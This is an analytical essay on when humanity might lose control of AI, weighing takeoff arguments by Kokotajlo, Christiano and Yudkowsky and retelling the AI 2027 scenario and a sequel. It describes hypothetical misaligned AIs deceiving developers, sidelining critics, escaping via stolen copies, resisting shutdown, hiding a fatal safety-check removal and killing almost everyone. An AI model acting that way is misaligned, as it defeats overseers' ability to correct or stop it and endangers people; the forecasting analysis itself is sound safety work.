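Without measurements, a model can produce almost any date. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models institutions that lose their abilities as they delegate more to AI, until they pass a threshold where the loss becomes irreversible. They reach it after 40 to 50 years with slow rates of decline, 15 to 20 with middling rates, and 8 to 12 with fast rates. The fast rates are at least five times the slow ones, whereas the climate scientists tested errors of 10%. The paper concludes that the threshold is robust because it appears in all three cases.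 But all three use the same model, so the threshold could be a product of the model's design.

It is hard to predict how long safety research, regulation or international agreements would take, and estimates of lead times for safety projects are mostly guesses. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) shows how a deadline could be calculated for one case, in which two countries agree to restrain their AI development and each worries that the other will break the agreement in secret. The time available to respond is the time a secret project needs to catch up, minus the delay in putting a response into effect. As computing power grows, catching up takes less time, so this window shrinks and the countries need more monitoring. In the paper's example, the agreement stops being workable when the window falls below about 6.9 months. If a response took three months to put into effect, the agreement would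 be workable only if a secret project needed at least 9.9 months to catch up. The 6.9 months depends on assumed values for what each country stands to gain or lose and what monitoring costs.

There are several candidates for the threshold. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares two official definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Under the International AI Safety Report's definition, AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A company that lost control of a model for a week, then regained it, could meet the European definition but not the report's. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control to varying degrees, and to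 systems far below superintelligence. If so, a forecaster has to choose how much loss counts, as the climate scientists had to choose between 1.5°C and 2°C.

The tolerated probability is the easiest of the four to supply because someone only has to choose it, but AI companies have mostly avoided choosing one. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they usually define acceptable risk by the capability levels that trigger extra precautions, rather than by a maximum probability of a given harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 0% on whether it states a risk tolerance in numbers. The choice of probability can change a deadline substantially. In the climate model, raising the required chance of success from 67% to 95% brought the moderate policy's deadline for 2°C forward by 13 years.

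## Whether the point of no return comes before or after transformative AI

Many people publish forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, but nobody can yet calculate the point of no return, the last date for action on AI. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that it can't be found by subtracting a fixed number of years from a forecast of transformative AI. He thought there was a good chance that the point of no return would come years before world economic growth reached 9% a year, about three times the present rate, though he allowed that it might also come years afterwards.

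### Two capabilities and two delays

Faster growth and the loss of control would both be effects of what AI can do. Kokotajlo thought other possible causes of faster growth, such as fusion power and space mining, were unlikely to speed up the world economy within twenty years. Predicting AI from economic growth therefore gets the causes backwards. He compared it to predicting how much fossil fuel people will burn by extrapolating the temperature. One of his examples was David Roodman's model of long-run growth, in which the median date for gross world product reaching infinity is 2047. Kokotajlo calculated that this would imply transformative AI in about 2037, but he didn't think anyone should rely on that date.

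Both effects take time. Suppose AI becomes able to speed up growth at date C_G, and growth responds after a delay of L_G years. Suppose also that AI becomes able to cause a point of no return at date C_P, and the point of no return follows after L_P years. It then comes before the faster growth if

C_P + L_P < C_G + L_G

which is the same as

C_P − C_G < L_G − L_P

The left side of the second line is how much later the dangerous capabilities arrive, and the right side is how much longer growth takes to respond. If growth responds slowly enough, the dangerous capabilities can have their effect first even if they arrive second. The table gives an example of each order, with invented dates.

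| | Slow adoption | Quick adoption |
|---|---|---|
| AI can speed up growth | 2030 | 2030 |
| Delay before growth responds | 6 years | 2 years |
| Growth speeds up | 2036 | 2032 |
| AI can cause a point of no return | 2032 | 2034 |
| Delay before it does | 1 year | 3 years |
| Point of no return | 2033 | 2037 |

If adoption is slow, the dangerous capabilities arrive two years after those needed for fast growth but take five fewer years to have their effect, so the point of no return comes three years before the growth. If adoption is quick, the dangerous capabilities arrive four years after those needed for fast growth and also take longer to have their effect, so people have five years of fast growth before the point of no return.

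Cotra's definition counts AI as transformative once it is capable of speeding up economic growth, even if growth has not yet sped up. If the AI of 2030 meets that definition, then in the slow case the point of no return comes three years after transformative AI and three years before its effect appears in the growth figures.

Kokotajlo argues that anyone who expects the point of no return to come close to the economic growth from transformative AI has to show that the capabilities behind each are closely related and take similar amounts of time to have their effects. Without such an argument, he writes, "variance and uncertainty are on my side". He is right that uncertainty makes growth a poor guide to when the point of no return will come. If the gap between the two events follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of four years, there is only a 20% chance that they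 fall within a year of each other. But the same curve gives a 50% chance that growth comes first, so uncertainty alone doesn't show which is more likely to come first. In a later review of his own essay, Kokotajlo wrote that the point of no return will probably come first. To support that claim, he needs reasons to think that dangerous capabilities arrive sooner or act faster than useful ones.

### Routes to an early point of no return

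Kokotajlo brainstorms reasons why the point of no return might come before AI speeds up economic growth. The first is fast takeoff, in which AI might go from doing nothing important, to doing everything badly and expensively, to doing everything well and cheaply, before the economy has time to react. A milder version involves research and development tools, with each generation helping to build the next. By the time one generation has spread widely enough to push growth above 3%, researchers have already built several better ones. If one of those can quickly cause a point of no return, the growth from the earlier generation comes too late to serve as a warning.

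In other scenarios, an AI system takes political or military control before it changes the economy. Kokotajlo gives three reasons why this might happen. First, the skills needed to win at politics or war might be easier to develop in AI than the skills needed for most jobs, since researchers have often been wrong about which skills would be hard. Second, new abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. A government or a large company could afford an AI that costs a million dollars a day to run, and that single AI could steer a political faction. But nobody would pay that much to replace an accountant, and AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces to speed up the whole economy. Third, taking power can be faster than changing the economy. Companies need years to design and test products, build factories and compete with established firms, whereas Hernán Cortés conquered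 Mexico in two years, though Kokotajlo admits that many wars take longer.

A misaligned AI might not need to take control if it could neutralise its opponents, because its position would then improve with time. In 2020, Kokotajlo described those opponents as a tiny group of researchers and "weirdos" who wrote blog posts. If developers used a faulty safety method and produced a misaligned system, the system would only have to convince people in power that the method had worked. Some important people would probably be saying so already, and the system could support them. Rival misaligned systems would all benefit from sidelining the people who worry about safety, even while fighting each other, as European empires fought each other while conquering other continents.

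This route seems to need the least time and the least capable AI, but it works only while the opposition is small and easy to ignore. If weaker systems have already alarmed the public, the AI has many more people to persuade. It also has to keep persuading them, since a government that ignores a warning this year could act on it next year.

People might do the same thing with AI that has no goals of its own. A company or government project that dismisses the risk could use its latest systems to win the argument about whether the risk is real. Persuasion tools could also damage public reasoning generally, as in Kokotajlo's first post. Or superpowers in a new cold war might keep their best AI secret, so that technology which could speed up growth never reaches the market. Secrecy alone doesn't cause a point of no return, but it lengthens the delay before growth speeds up, which gives the other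 routes more time.

The last group of stories is based on the idea that destroying the world may be easier than speeding up its growth. Kokotajlo writes that dozens of actors can already cause an existential catastrophe, while none can noticeably speed up world growth. An AI that expected its developers to replace it with a system with different goals might see destruction, or the threat of it, as its best option. But states with large nuclear arsenals have had them for decades without causing such a catastrophe, because hardly anyone wants one. If AI capabilities are similar, they could exist for a long time before any human or AI had a motive to use them to cause a catastrophe.

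Kokotajlo emphasizes the length of the list because only one of these things has to happen before growth speeds up. If there were five independent routes, each with a 15% chance of happening before then, the chance that at least one did would be about 56%. But the routes aren't independent, because most become less likely if companies adopt AI quickly or the public becomes alarmed early. If all five depended on the same circumstances, the chance could be as low as 15%.

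### Whether the skills arrive together

Kokotajlo also sketches what he calls a fork argument, which is meant to work whichever way AI develops. If the skills that matter arrive together, he expects a fast takeoff, in which growth speeds up shortly after the point of no return, too late to serve as a warning. If they arrive separately, the skills that speed up growth might come before or after the dangerous ones, so growth is still a poor guide to the danger.

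AI skills could all arrive together and still arrive slowly, so the first half of Kokotajlo's dilemma needs a further assumption. Suppose AI improves at everything at the same pace for ten years. The economy would speed up as the danger rose, and growth would be a reasonable measure of the danger. To get a fast takeoff, Kokotajlo has to assume that the stage in which AI does everything "badly and expensively" is short. The second half of the dilemma is sounder, but it shows only that the order in which skills arrive is uncertain, and gives no reason to expect the dangerous ones first.

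### The case for growth coming first

Christiano thinks that world economic growth will speed up before the point of no return. In his essay *Takeoff Speeds*, he argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is still very valuable. If a developer can raise some amount of money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worthwhile for someone to spend half as much on an AI that could transform the world without taking it over. The weaker systems would therefore affect the economy before the dangerous one existed.

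A "slow" takeoff in Paul Christiano's sense can be much faster than one in Nick Bostrom's. Christiano requires only that the world economy complete one four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling, whereas Bostrom's slow takeoff, as AI Impacts describes it, lasts decades or centuries.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to write about AI takeover, rejected almost every step of this argument. When he and Christiano debated the essay in 2021, Yudkowsky said he expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until everybody suddenly died. He argued that small improvements in technology can have huge effects. In a nuclear reactor, the chain reaction dies out if each split atom causes an average of 0.999 further splits, but keeps growing if the average is 1.001. Similarly, chimpanzees have nearly all of the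 human brain's machinery but have made no progress toward reaching the Moon.

Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas developers will push their systems to be as useful as possible at every stage. He thought that if a system could improve itself to a dangerous level in a day, an earlier system could have done the same in a month, and so would have reached that level first.

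Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about how long AI would take to speed up economic growth. Yudkowsky said that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day but then need years to get permission to sell it. In his example, the company that ends the world could have used the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but everyone would die a few years before regulators would have approved it. Christiano said AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment. Some governments might block these improvements, but he thought it improbable that all would. In a later conversation, he told Kokotajlo that AI products would take far less time to develop than past products, so companies could deploy a system and speed up the economy before a much better system existed.

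History supports a long delay, at least for earlier technologies. In a comment on Kokotajlo's essay, Matthew Barnett quoted the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt on inventions such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer. Businesses had to restructure at great cost before they could use these inventions well, so such a technology can reduce output at first. AI might shorten the process by doing much of the restructuring itself, but AI good enough to reorganise a company is closer to the dangerous kind.

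Even smooth progress can show up in the growth figures very late. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* illustrates this by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. If the AI part begins as 0.1% of world output and quadruples every year, while the rest grows by 3%, world growth is about 3% in the first year, 4% in the second, 7% in the third, 19% in the fourth, 58% in the fifth and 142% in the sixth. When the first one-year doubling begins, the economy has grown by only about two-thirds over the previous four years. By Christiano's definition this is a fast takeoff, although the AI part has grown at a constant rate. If the AI part tripled every year instead, the economy would complete a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling began.

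Christiano gives fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He told Yudkowsky that the world economy would very likely grow by 10% in some year "before doom", but added that this might come too late to be helpful. Such a year would meet Kokotajlo's standard for a speed-up, but if it came only months before the point of no return, it would be no use to anyone whose project takes five years.

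Growth could also come first by a wide margin, with people in charge of a transformed economy for years or decades. Yudkowsky imagined a case, which he thought far-fetched, in which someone uses fairly crude AI on social media to persuade voters to allow open borders and more housing, and the world economy doubles in four years. AI that can end the world takes another four years to build. He didn't care about this case, because everyone still dies at the end. But those years would matter a great deal to people trying to reduce the risk.

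In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives a median date of 2034 for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs within three years of reaching that capability, and a 50% chance within ten. He gives the same odds for reaching the point of no return, after which people can no longer stop AI, but only a 75% chance that it comes within fifty years. In the scenario he finds most likely, world output rises sharply in the late 2030s and early 2040s, and the point of no return comes at around the same time.

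Alexander calls his estimate for the point of no return "hand-wavey", but his reasoning is a good answer to Kokotajlo's demand for a link between the two delays. An AI probably can't put itself beyond human control until it is either far superior to people or deeply embedded in government and the economy. If it has to be embedded, the process that raises growth also brings the point of no return closer, and regulations that slow growth will also delay the point of no return. Alexander thinks the easiest exception would be a superhumanly persuasive AI, which could convince people not to stop it even before it had spread widely.

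His definition also tends to give a later date than Kokotajlo's, because it sets the point of no return at the time when humanity as a whole, not just the people who work on AI risk, would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity.

### European expansion as a precedent

Kokotajlo cites the European empires as a historical case in which power shifted before growth did. By 1700, European states ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. Their ships dominated the oceans, and they held ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. Yet world growth still seemed to be on the path it had followed since antiquity. The industrial revolution began around 1760, and growth picked up strongly only around 1850. Nobody in the year 1000 could have said which part of the world would come to dominate the rest, but Kokotajlo thinks the answer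 was fairly clear by 1700 and that people outside Europe could do little to change it.

Christiano has described slow takeoff as like the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, the 150 years from 1700 to 1850 would shrink to between 18 months and 15 years. So even in this scenario, people might lose control long before growth took off.

The growth of European territory fits poorly with Kokotajlo's claim that most of the conquering happened before growth accelerated. Europeans controlled about 35% of the world's land in 1800 and about 85% on the eve of the First World War, according to the Milestone Documents textbook *Origins and Modes*. They gained nearly three-fifths of their prewar territory after 1800, much of it when industry was already making Europe richer. Territory is an imperfect test, though, because Kokotajlo claims that by 1700 nobody could have stopped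 the later conquests. To test that claim, a historian would have to judge what China, Japan or the Ottoman Empire could have done with another century of preparation.

Economic historians give Kokotajlo some support on the cause. Europeans conquered 84% of the globe between 1492 and 1914. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, Philip Hoffman rejects the usual explanations of geography, disease and the Industrial Revolution, and traces the conquests to military innovations that came out of Europe's political and economic history. *Disputing how Europe conquered the world* (Power, 2019) summarises his argument as saying that European rulers competed in a military "tournament" that drove the pace of innovation. If so, Europe became better at conquest for reasons that had little to do with overall economic growth, as Kokotajlo's argument requires. But Hoffman also thinks that another power could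 have dominated the world if conditions had been at all different, and Power presents Hoffman's account as one of two rival schools of thought.

The critics' most direct objection is that growth had already changed by 1700. One commenter on the essay used population as a rough proxy for economic size. World population grew by about 0.09% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.18% a year between 1500 and 1700. Britain's population more than doubled in those two centuries. An observer watching the leading countries would have noticed something unusual well before 1850.

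Kokotajlo answered with his own figures for gross world product, which grew by 0.12% a year in the first half of the seventeenth century and 0.40% a year in the second half. He said he had chosen 1700 because an observer could first have noticed the change then, and he thought the point of no return had already passed by that date. But he accepted that the case supported him less than he had believed. His figures are also very uncertain. They show even faster growth, 0.47% a year, in the first half of the fourteenth century, which he discounted as a recovery from earlier disasters.

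It isn't clear what trend the economy was on. In *a note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky suggests that growth may have accelerated gradually for thousands of years, or may have passed through separate phases, each with its own pace. If the acceleration was gradual, it was under way long before 1700 and has no single starting date. The discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity* also includes doubt that any simple model could fit ten thousand years of such varied history.

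The conquests depended on a good deal of help. In an earlier study, Kokotajlo (2020) reports that Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers at the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, alongside 80,000 to 200,000 native allies. The Spanish made up about 1% of the army at most. Smallpox was also spreading through the country, killing people on all sides and causing chaos. A critic argued that disease had done so much damage that Spanish weapons and tactics could explain little of the conquest. Kokotajlo replied that disease hadn't helped Europeans in the same way in Africa or Asia. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he had given an 80% probability that disease killed Cortés's allies and enemies in numbers within a factor of ten of each other. That prediction is a weak test, because it would hold even if disease had killed nine times as many enemies as allies.

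Kokotajlo did add the condition that a small force needs its target to be in some disarray, though he thinks such disarray is common. An AI might find it more easily, since many governments and companies already compete with each other. But the critic also questioned the choice of cases. Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese commander whom Kokotajlo uses as his Asian example, mostly took trading ports and didn't overthrow civilisations. Picking the most spectacular successes from history's many military campaigns makes conquest look easier than it was.

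Kokotajlo warns against relying too much on the analogy. He isn't sure what in the history would correspond to misaligned AI, and he wonders whether computers and the internet are like the ships, while AI is like the steam engine and is still to come. He concludes only that a point of no return before faster growth "won't be totally inconsistent" with history. The evidence supports that conclusion, but it can't show how likely that sequence is.

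### Growth as a warning sign

Kokotajlo's essay ends with three objections, one of which is that any measure will be an imperfect guide to the point of no return, and gross world product is at least concrete and easy to measure. Kokotajlo would rather have a vague definition of the right thing than a precise definition of the wrong one, and hopes people will find better measures.

His own suggestion for measuring takeoff speed shows how hard this is. He would call takeoff slower the more of five conditions hold in the period before the first major point of no return that AI might cause: people see smaller failures and can learn from them, the leading AI systems differ from one another, many more people worry about AI, several projects share the lead, and the world is already changing in strange ways. These are sensible things to want to know, but nobody can identify that period without already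 having some idea of when the point of no return will come.

He also describes a future in which growth figures would be badly misleading. A government takes over its country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is clever enough to neutralise its opponents, and the point of no return soon passes. But the AI is far too expensive to transform the economy, and it needs time to overcome the restrictions people have placed on it. World output therefore doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. An economist would classify this as a slow takeoff, even though the chance to prevent the catastrophe was lost before the growth began.

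Another objection is that investors might react sooner than the economy, so forecasters could watch the value of AI companies. Kokotajlo agrees that this would be a much better measure. A share price reflects a company's expected earnings, so it can rise years before the earnings do, which removes much of the delay. But share prices measure expected profit rather than danger, and they would miss a secret government project. Yudkowsky pointed out to Christiano that Tesla and Bitcoin had soared in value without much effect on housing or steel production.

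The remaining objection is that growth should come first, because there are many more ways to be economically useful than to cause a disaster, and AI should find some of the useful ones sooner. Kokotajlo replies that a few useful skills aren't enough to speed up the whole world economy. AI might have to automate 30% of the tasks that people do, and by then it could easily have the skills for at least one route to a point of no return.

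The strength of this reply depends on how many skills each route requires. Suppose AI has automated a random 30% of tasks and there are ten separate routes. If each route needs two particular skills, AI has a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) of having both for any given route, and the chance that at least one of the ten is open is about 61%. If each route needs five skills, that chance falls to about 2%. Neutralising a few critics might take only two or three skills, whereas seizing a country would take many more. Automation also won't proceed at random, because companies will start with whatever pays best. If that includes persuasion, programming and strategy, the dangerous skills will come early. If it is mostly translation and warehouse work, the economy could speed up well before AI can threaten anyone's control.

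Growth may also never speed up. Economists disagree about whether AI that could do most or all human tasks would cause a sharp break with past growth, and Clancy and Besiroglu debate the question in *The Great Inflection?*. Regulation might prevent such a break, or some essential work might still need people. In that case, people who waited for faster growth before acting would never act, even if AI had become dangerous.

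## Where the AI 2027 scenario places its branch point

The stories Kokotajlo told in 2020 about people running out of time were only a paragraph or so long and had no dates. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which he wrote with four co-authors, is much more detailed. It follows the development of AI up to a decision in October 2027. One choice leads to the death of almost everyone, and the other to a rich and peaceful world. This decision is the scenario's branch point, the event at which it splits into different endings. If it is also the point of no return, people lose their chance to prevent the catastrophe nearly three years before it becomes visible.

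The scenario comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded after he left OpenAI. To avoid singling out a real company, the story calls the leading American developer OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent.

### Writing forwards, then backwards

Kokotajlo and colleagues started from the present, wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, and continued this way until they reached an ending. They weren't aiming for a particular ending, and they scrapped the story and started again many times. The version they kept ends in disaster because the leading company keeps racing.

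The AI 2027 team wrote the hopeful ending afterwards. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that they had no time to write a whole new story, so they assumed an acceptable outcome and looked for the smallest change that could plausibly lead to it. In the change they chose, the company slows down for a few months and uses up its lead over China on safety research.

The two endings are therefore different kinds of evidence. The racing ending describes what five forecasters found most plausible at each step. They wrote the slowdown ending to reach a good outcome, so it describes one way that could happen but doesn't show that slowing down would probably work. Looking for the smallest change to the story may also have led them to put the branch point late, because a late change leaves most of the text as it was. If they had looked for the most reliable route to a good outcome, they might have branched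 earlier, with a law or a treaty in 2026.

Even the racing ending is unlikely as a whole. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11% chance of happening. The scenario's dates also tend to be early, because it leaves out wars, scandals and other surprises, most of which would delay AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the pace of progress in 2027 roughly their median guess, but they think it could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. At those extremes, the nine months between the first superhuman programmer and superintelligence would become almost four years or less than two months. Kokotajlo's own median date for AGI moved to 2028 while he was writing the scenario, and he later moved it to 2029.

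### The choice in October 2027

In the story, OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can do AI research. By September 2027 it has a system, Agent-4, that does this research better than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed, and they improve its methods as much in a week as human researchers would in a year.

Agent-4 is misaligned, and OpenBrain's safety researchers begin to suspect it. Several test results could each have an innocent explanation, but together they suggest that the system is working against its developers. The researchers want to stop using Agent-4, go back to its predecessor and build something more transparent, even if it is less capable. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. At Agent-4's speed, OpenBrain would lose more than eight years of ordinary progress by pausing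 for two months.

In October, a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders, joined by India, Israel, Russia and China, hold summits to demand a pause. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials to manage the project jointly.

The safety researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4, since relying on a misaligned system could lead to an AI takeover. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while research continues at almost full speed.

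AI 2027 tells a single story until a committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the racing ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, so humanity's future in the scenario depends on how two members vote.

### The racing ending by date

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | AI can do the work of the best human programmers, but faster and cheaply |
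| August 2027 | AI can do all the intellectual work of AI research at a superhuman level |
| October 2027 | The committee votes to keep using Agent-4 |
| November 2027 | The United States turns down a Chinese offer to pause AI development |
| December 2027 | AI reaches superintelligence |
| End of 2028 | AI-run factories produce a million robots a month |
| 2029 | The United States and China sign a peace deal, which is really a bargain between their misaligned AI systems |
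| Mid-2030 | The AI kills almost everyone |

The August date comes from an appendix. In the main story, Agent-4 appears in the chapter for September.

About two years and eight months pass between the vote and the killings, and life improves for most people in between. By 2029 most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, and people trust AI more each week that nothing goes wrong. People laugh at those who warned of a takeover, because the disasters they predicted have not happened. Anyone who waited for visible harm before acting would be more than two years too late.

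Economic growth would also have been a late signal. At the time of the vote, AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, although it has created some new ones. Unemployment has risen by one percentage point in a year but remains well within its historical range, and economists disagree about AI's effect on the economy. Growth is very fast by the December holidays, about two months after the vote, and extreme by mid-2028, once the company has released a superintelligent system to the public. Kokotajlo and colleagues give no yearly figures, but they write that growth speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude (roughly 32 times) over a few years. If the world economy now doubles every 20 years, as they assume, it would then double in less than eight months.

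If the definition of transformative AI requires a full year of growth ten times faster than today's, AI would therefore probably meet it in 2028 or 2029, after both the vote and superintelligence. A forecaster relying on annual statistics would not have the 2028 figure until early 2029. Cotra's definition requires only the capability. AI might meet it around the time of the vote, since the leaked tests already show that Agent-4 could automate most office jobs.

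This order of events depends on what the companies automate first. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he expects them to start with AI research rather than, say, legal work, so most people will still be doing their jobs in much the same way when AI becomes superintelligent. He said the economic transformation takes a whole year in the story because he expects lobbying, regulation and slow adoption to hold it up "enormously". To estimate the delay, he and his co-authors looked at how quickly countries converted their factories during the Second World War, then guessed that superintelligent managers could do it five times faster. Kokotajlo had argued since 2020 that the point of no return could easily come before economic growth sped up. The scenario shows how that could happen, but it isn't independent evidence that it will.

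### Chances after the vote

In the racing ending, people still have chances to stop after the vote, even though the vote separates the two endings and is therefore the obvious candidate for the point of no return. In November, China's leader offers major concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development. He fears that American AI could topple his government, and Chinese safety researchers have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger. Most of the American public wants to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that the country has no reason to stop when it is winning, and he agrees.

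In December, people could probably still switch the system off if they tried. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that this was "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future, which puts their point of no return about two months after the vote.

Other groups lose their chance to change the outcome earlier. In July 2027, OpenBrain's American competitors ask for regulation to slow it down, but the company already has the President's support. The safety researchers lose most of their influence in October, when they fail to persuade the committee. They keep writing urgent memos, which the company ignores. The President and the Chinese government can change the outcome until the end of the year.

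These dates are close together because influence falls so quickly. A forecaster with a demanding standard for "significant" influence might say that humanity as a whole loses it in October, while one with a looser standard might say December. That two-month gap is small compared with the decades over which influence could decline in other scenarios.

The slowdown ending has a similar moment later. In April 2028, OpenBrain builds a superintelligence called Safer-4. It seems to be aligned, but AI systems wrote most of the tests and safety argument. The safety team has "just one shot to get this right", because if Safer-4 is misaligned, they won't find out until it is too late. Some of them beg for more time, but DeepCent is close behind and OpenBrain carries on. Safer-4 turns out to be safe. If it hadn't been, the point of no return would have come around April 2028, six months after the committee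 voted to be careful.

### Chances before the vote

The committee meets only because somebody noticed signs of misalignment. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues say they find it "very plausible" that nobody would have noticed, because they don't know how hard the leading company would look or how many experts it would have. Without the discovery, there would have been no memo, leak or vote. The last real chance to keep control might then have been an earlier decision about how much to spend on checking for misalignment.

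OpenBrain devotes very little to alignment and monitoring. At the start of 2027, 200 of its researchers know what its best model can do. Of these, 140 work on making AI more capable and 10 work on alignment. The company uses about 1% of its computing power to monitor Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, it brings in several dozen outside experts within weeks, increasing its alignment expertise about fivefold. Kokotajlo and colleagues also suggest that it could raise the share of its computing power used for alignment training from 1% to something like 40%. OpenBrain could have done all of this in January, nine months before the vote.

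Two other early decisions make the vote harder. In March 2027, OpenBrain adopts a design that stops its AI from reasoning in readable English. Kokotajlo and colleagues think if the leading systems still reasoned mostly in English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and their story would be more hopeful. OpenBrain also protects its models too weakly to stop China from stealing one in February 2027, and DeepCent, which is about six months behind in mid-2026, is two months behind by August 2027. With a six-month lead, OpenBrain could have paused for a while without falling behind, and the committee would have had less reason to keep going.

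A simple calculation helps to compare the vote with the earlier decisions. Suppose that things go well only if the researchers notice the problem, the committee then votes to slow down, and the slowdown works. The chance of a good outcome is

P = d × v × s

where d is the chance that the researchers notice, v is the chance that the committee then votes to slow down, and s is the chance that slowing down works. If these are 30%, 50% and 40%, the chance of a good outcome is 6%. Making the committee certain to slow down would raise it to 12%, and raising the chance of noticing to 70% would raise it to 14%. With these invented numbers, someone planning in January 2027 would do slightly better to pay for more checks than to win over the future committee members. Once the researchers have noticed, though, the vote decides between a 40% chance of a good outcome and none.

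The spending decision is therefore the point of no return only if it makes discovery very unlikely. If the chance of discovery were 2%, the chance of a good outcome would be less than 1% even if the committee were certain to slow down. If the chance of discovery were 30%, a good outcome would still be likely enough to be worth working for after the company had set its budget.

### Whether slowing down would work

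Perhaps the slowdown would have failed, and neither decision could have saved anyone. If the slowdown had only a 5% chance of working, the committee could reduce the risk by at most 5 percentage points in October. Anyone who counted only reductions of 10 points or more as significant would say the point of no return had already passed.

Kokotajlo and colleagues share some of this doubt. They write that the slowdown ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions", and describe it as their best guess at how people could muddle through with luck, hard work on alignment and "virtuous people winning power struggles". They think slowing down is the better choice, but don't endorse many of the actions in either ending. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the path was terrifying, that things could go badly wrong at every point, and that the ending shows humanity "getting quite lucky".

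The researchers' luck begins soon after the vote, when they find enough evidence to shut down Agent-4. They build a safer system, which speeds up research by a factor of 20 instead of 70. By January 2028, about three months after the vote, they have a training method that produces an aligned AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do this without AI. In the story, AI systems that the researchers don't fully trust do most of the work, and the researchers have to judge whether it is sound.

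The politics has to go well too. By December, OpenBrain has lost its lead because of the slowdown. It stays competitive because the President has shut down five American rivals' AI projects and had them sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%. China considers going to war but doesn't. A few of the project's leaders fantasise about using the AI to take over the world, but none tries to.

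One reviewer who admired the scenario as a whole considered the racing ending the only realistic one. The reviewer doubted that political leaders would take misalignment as seriously as they do in the other ending, and expected any country that stopped to rebuild its AI to be overtaken. The reviewer also thought that Agent-4 would escape from the company's computers before anyone could shut it down. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it would stay, because it would lose more than it gained if people noticed the escape, but they admit they could be wrong. If Agent-4 had escaped by September, the committee would have met too late in both endings.

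The critics' strongest point is that the slowdown ending requires so much to happen in three months. But this counts against a late slowdown by one company with a rival close behind, and people could have taken other measures earlier. Kokotajlo said in the 80,000 Hours interview that he would rather aim for domestic regulation and an international agreement than for either ending. He put the chance of a good future at roughly 25 to 30%, though he warned against taking the number too seriously. Governments would need time to negotiate an international agreement and set up a way to verify compliance, so they would have to begin well before October 2027.

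## Scenarios that place the loss of control elsewhere

In *AI 2027*, a committee could still have kept control in October 2027 by shutting down its most capable AI. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the American president orders the same shutdown in the same month, but the AI has already arranged for a copy of itself to reach China. Other writers place the decisive event inside a single company or in the White House in 2029, or do not tie it to a particular place.

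### Shutting down an AI that has already escaped

The new scenario changes two main assumptions. OpenBrain, the fictional leading company, now has two American rivals only a month behind it, which the scenario's creators thought was closer to the real industry at the start of 2026. Agent-4, OpenBrain's misaligned AI, also resists when it expects people to shut it down. Kokotajlo admits that the AI's failure to resist in the hopeful ending of AI 2027 was a flaw.

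Competition leaves the companies needing money, so they release powerful systems earlier and the public sees more of what AI can do. In the early summer of 2027, a hospital network uses a rival company's AI to update the software that dispenses medication. To make the software faster, the AI removes a rarely triggered safety check, and four intensive-care patients die. The company's records show that the AI had identified the risk of an overdose and didn't tell the engineers. Protests follow, and Congress makes the leading companies submit their models for government testing. When a memo about Agent-4's misalignment leaks in October, officials are more ready to act than they were in AI 2027.

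By then they have missed their best chance. Agent-4 helps run OpenBrain's cybersecurity, and in early October it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and hides the evidence. The copy allies with China's leading AI, which is also misaligned. In late October the President orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4, but on 5 November it spreads copies of itself across the internet. More than a dozen governments start using them, and some put them in charge of weapons.

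The two misaligned AIs estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world, so in December they negotiate with Elara-3, an aligned American AI. They leave Earth alone in return for three-quarters of the rest of the universe. The White House accepts, and the public hears only about an arms control treaty.

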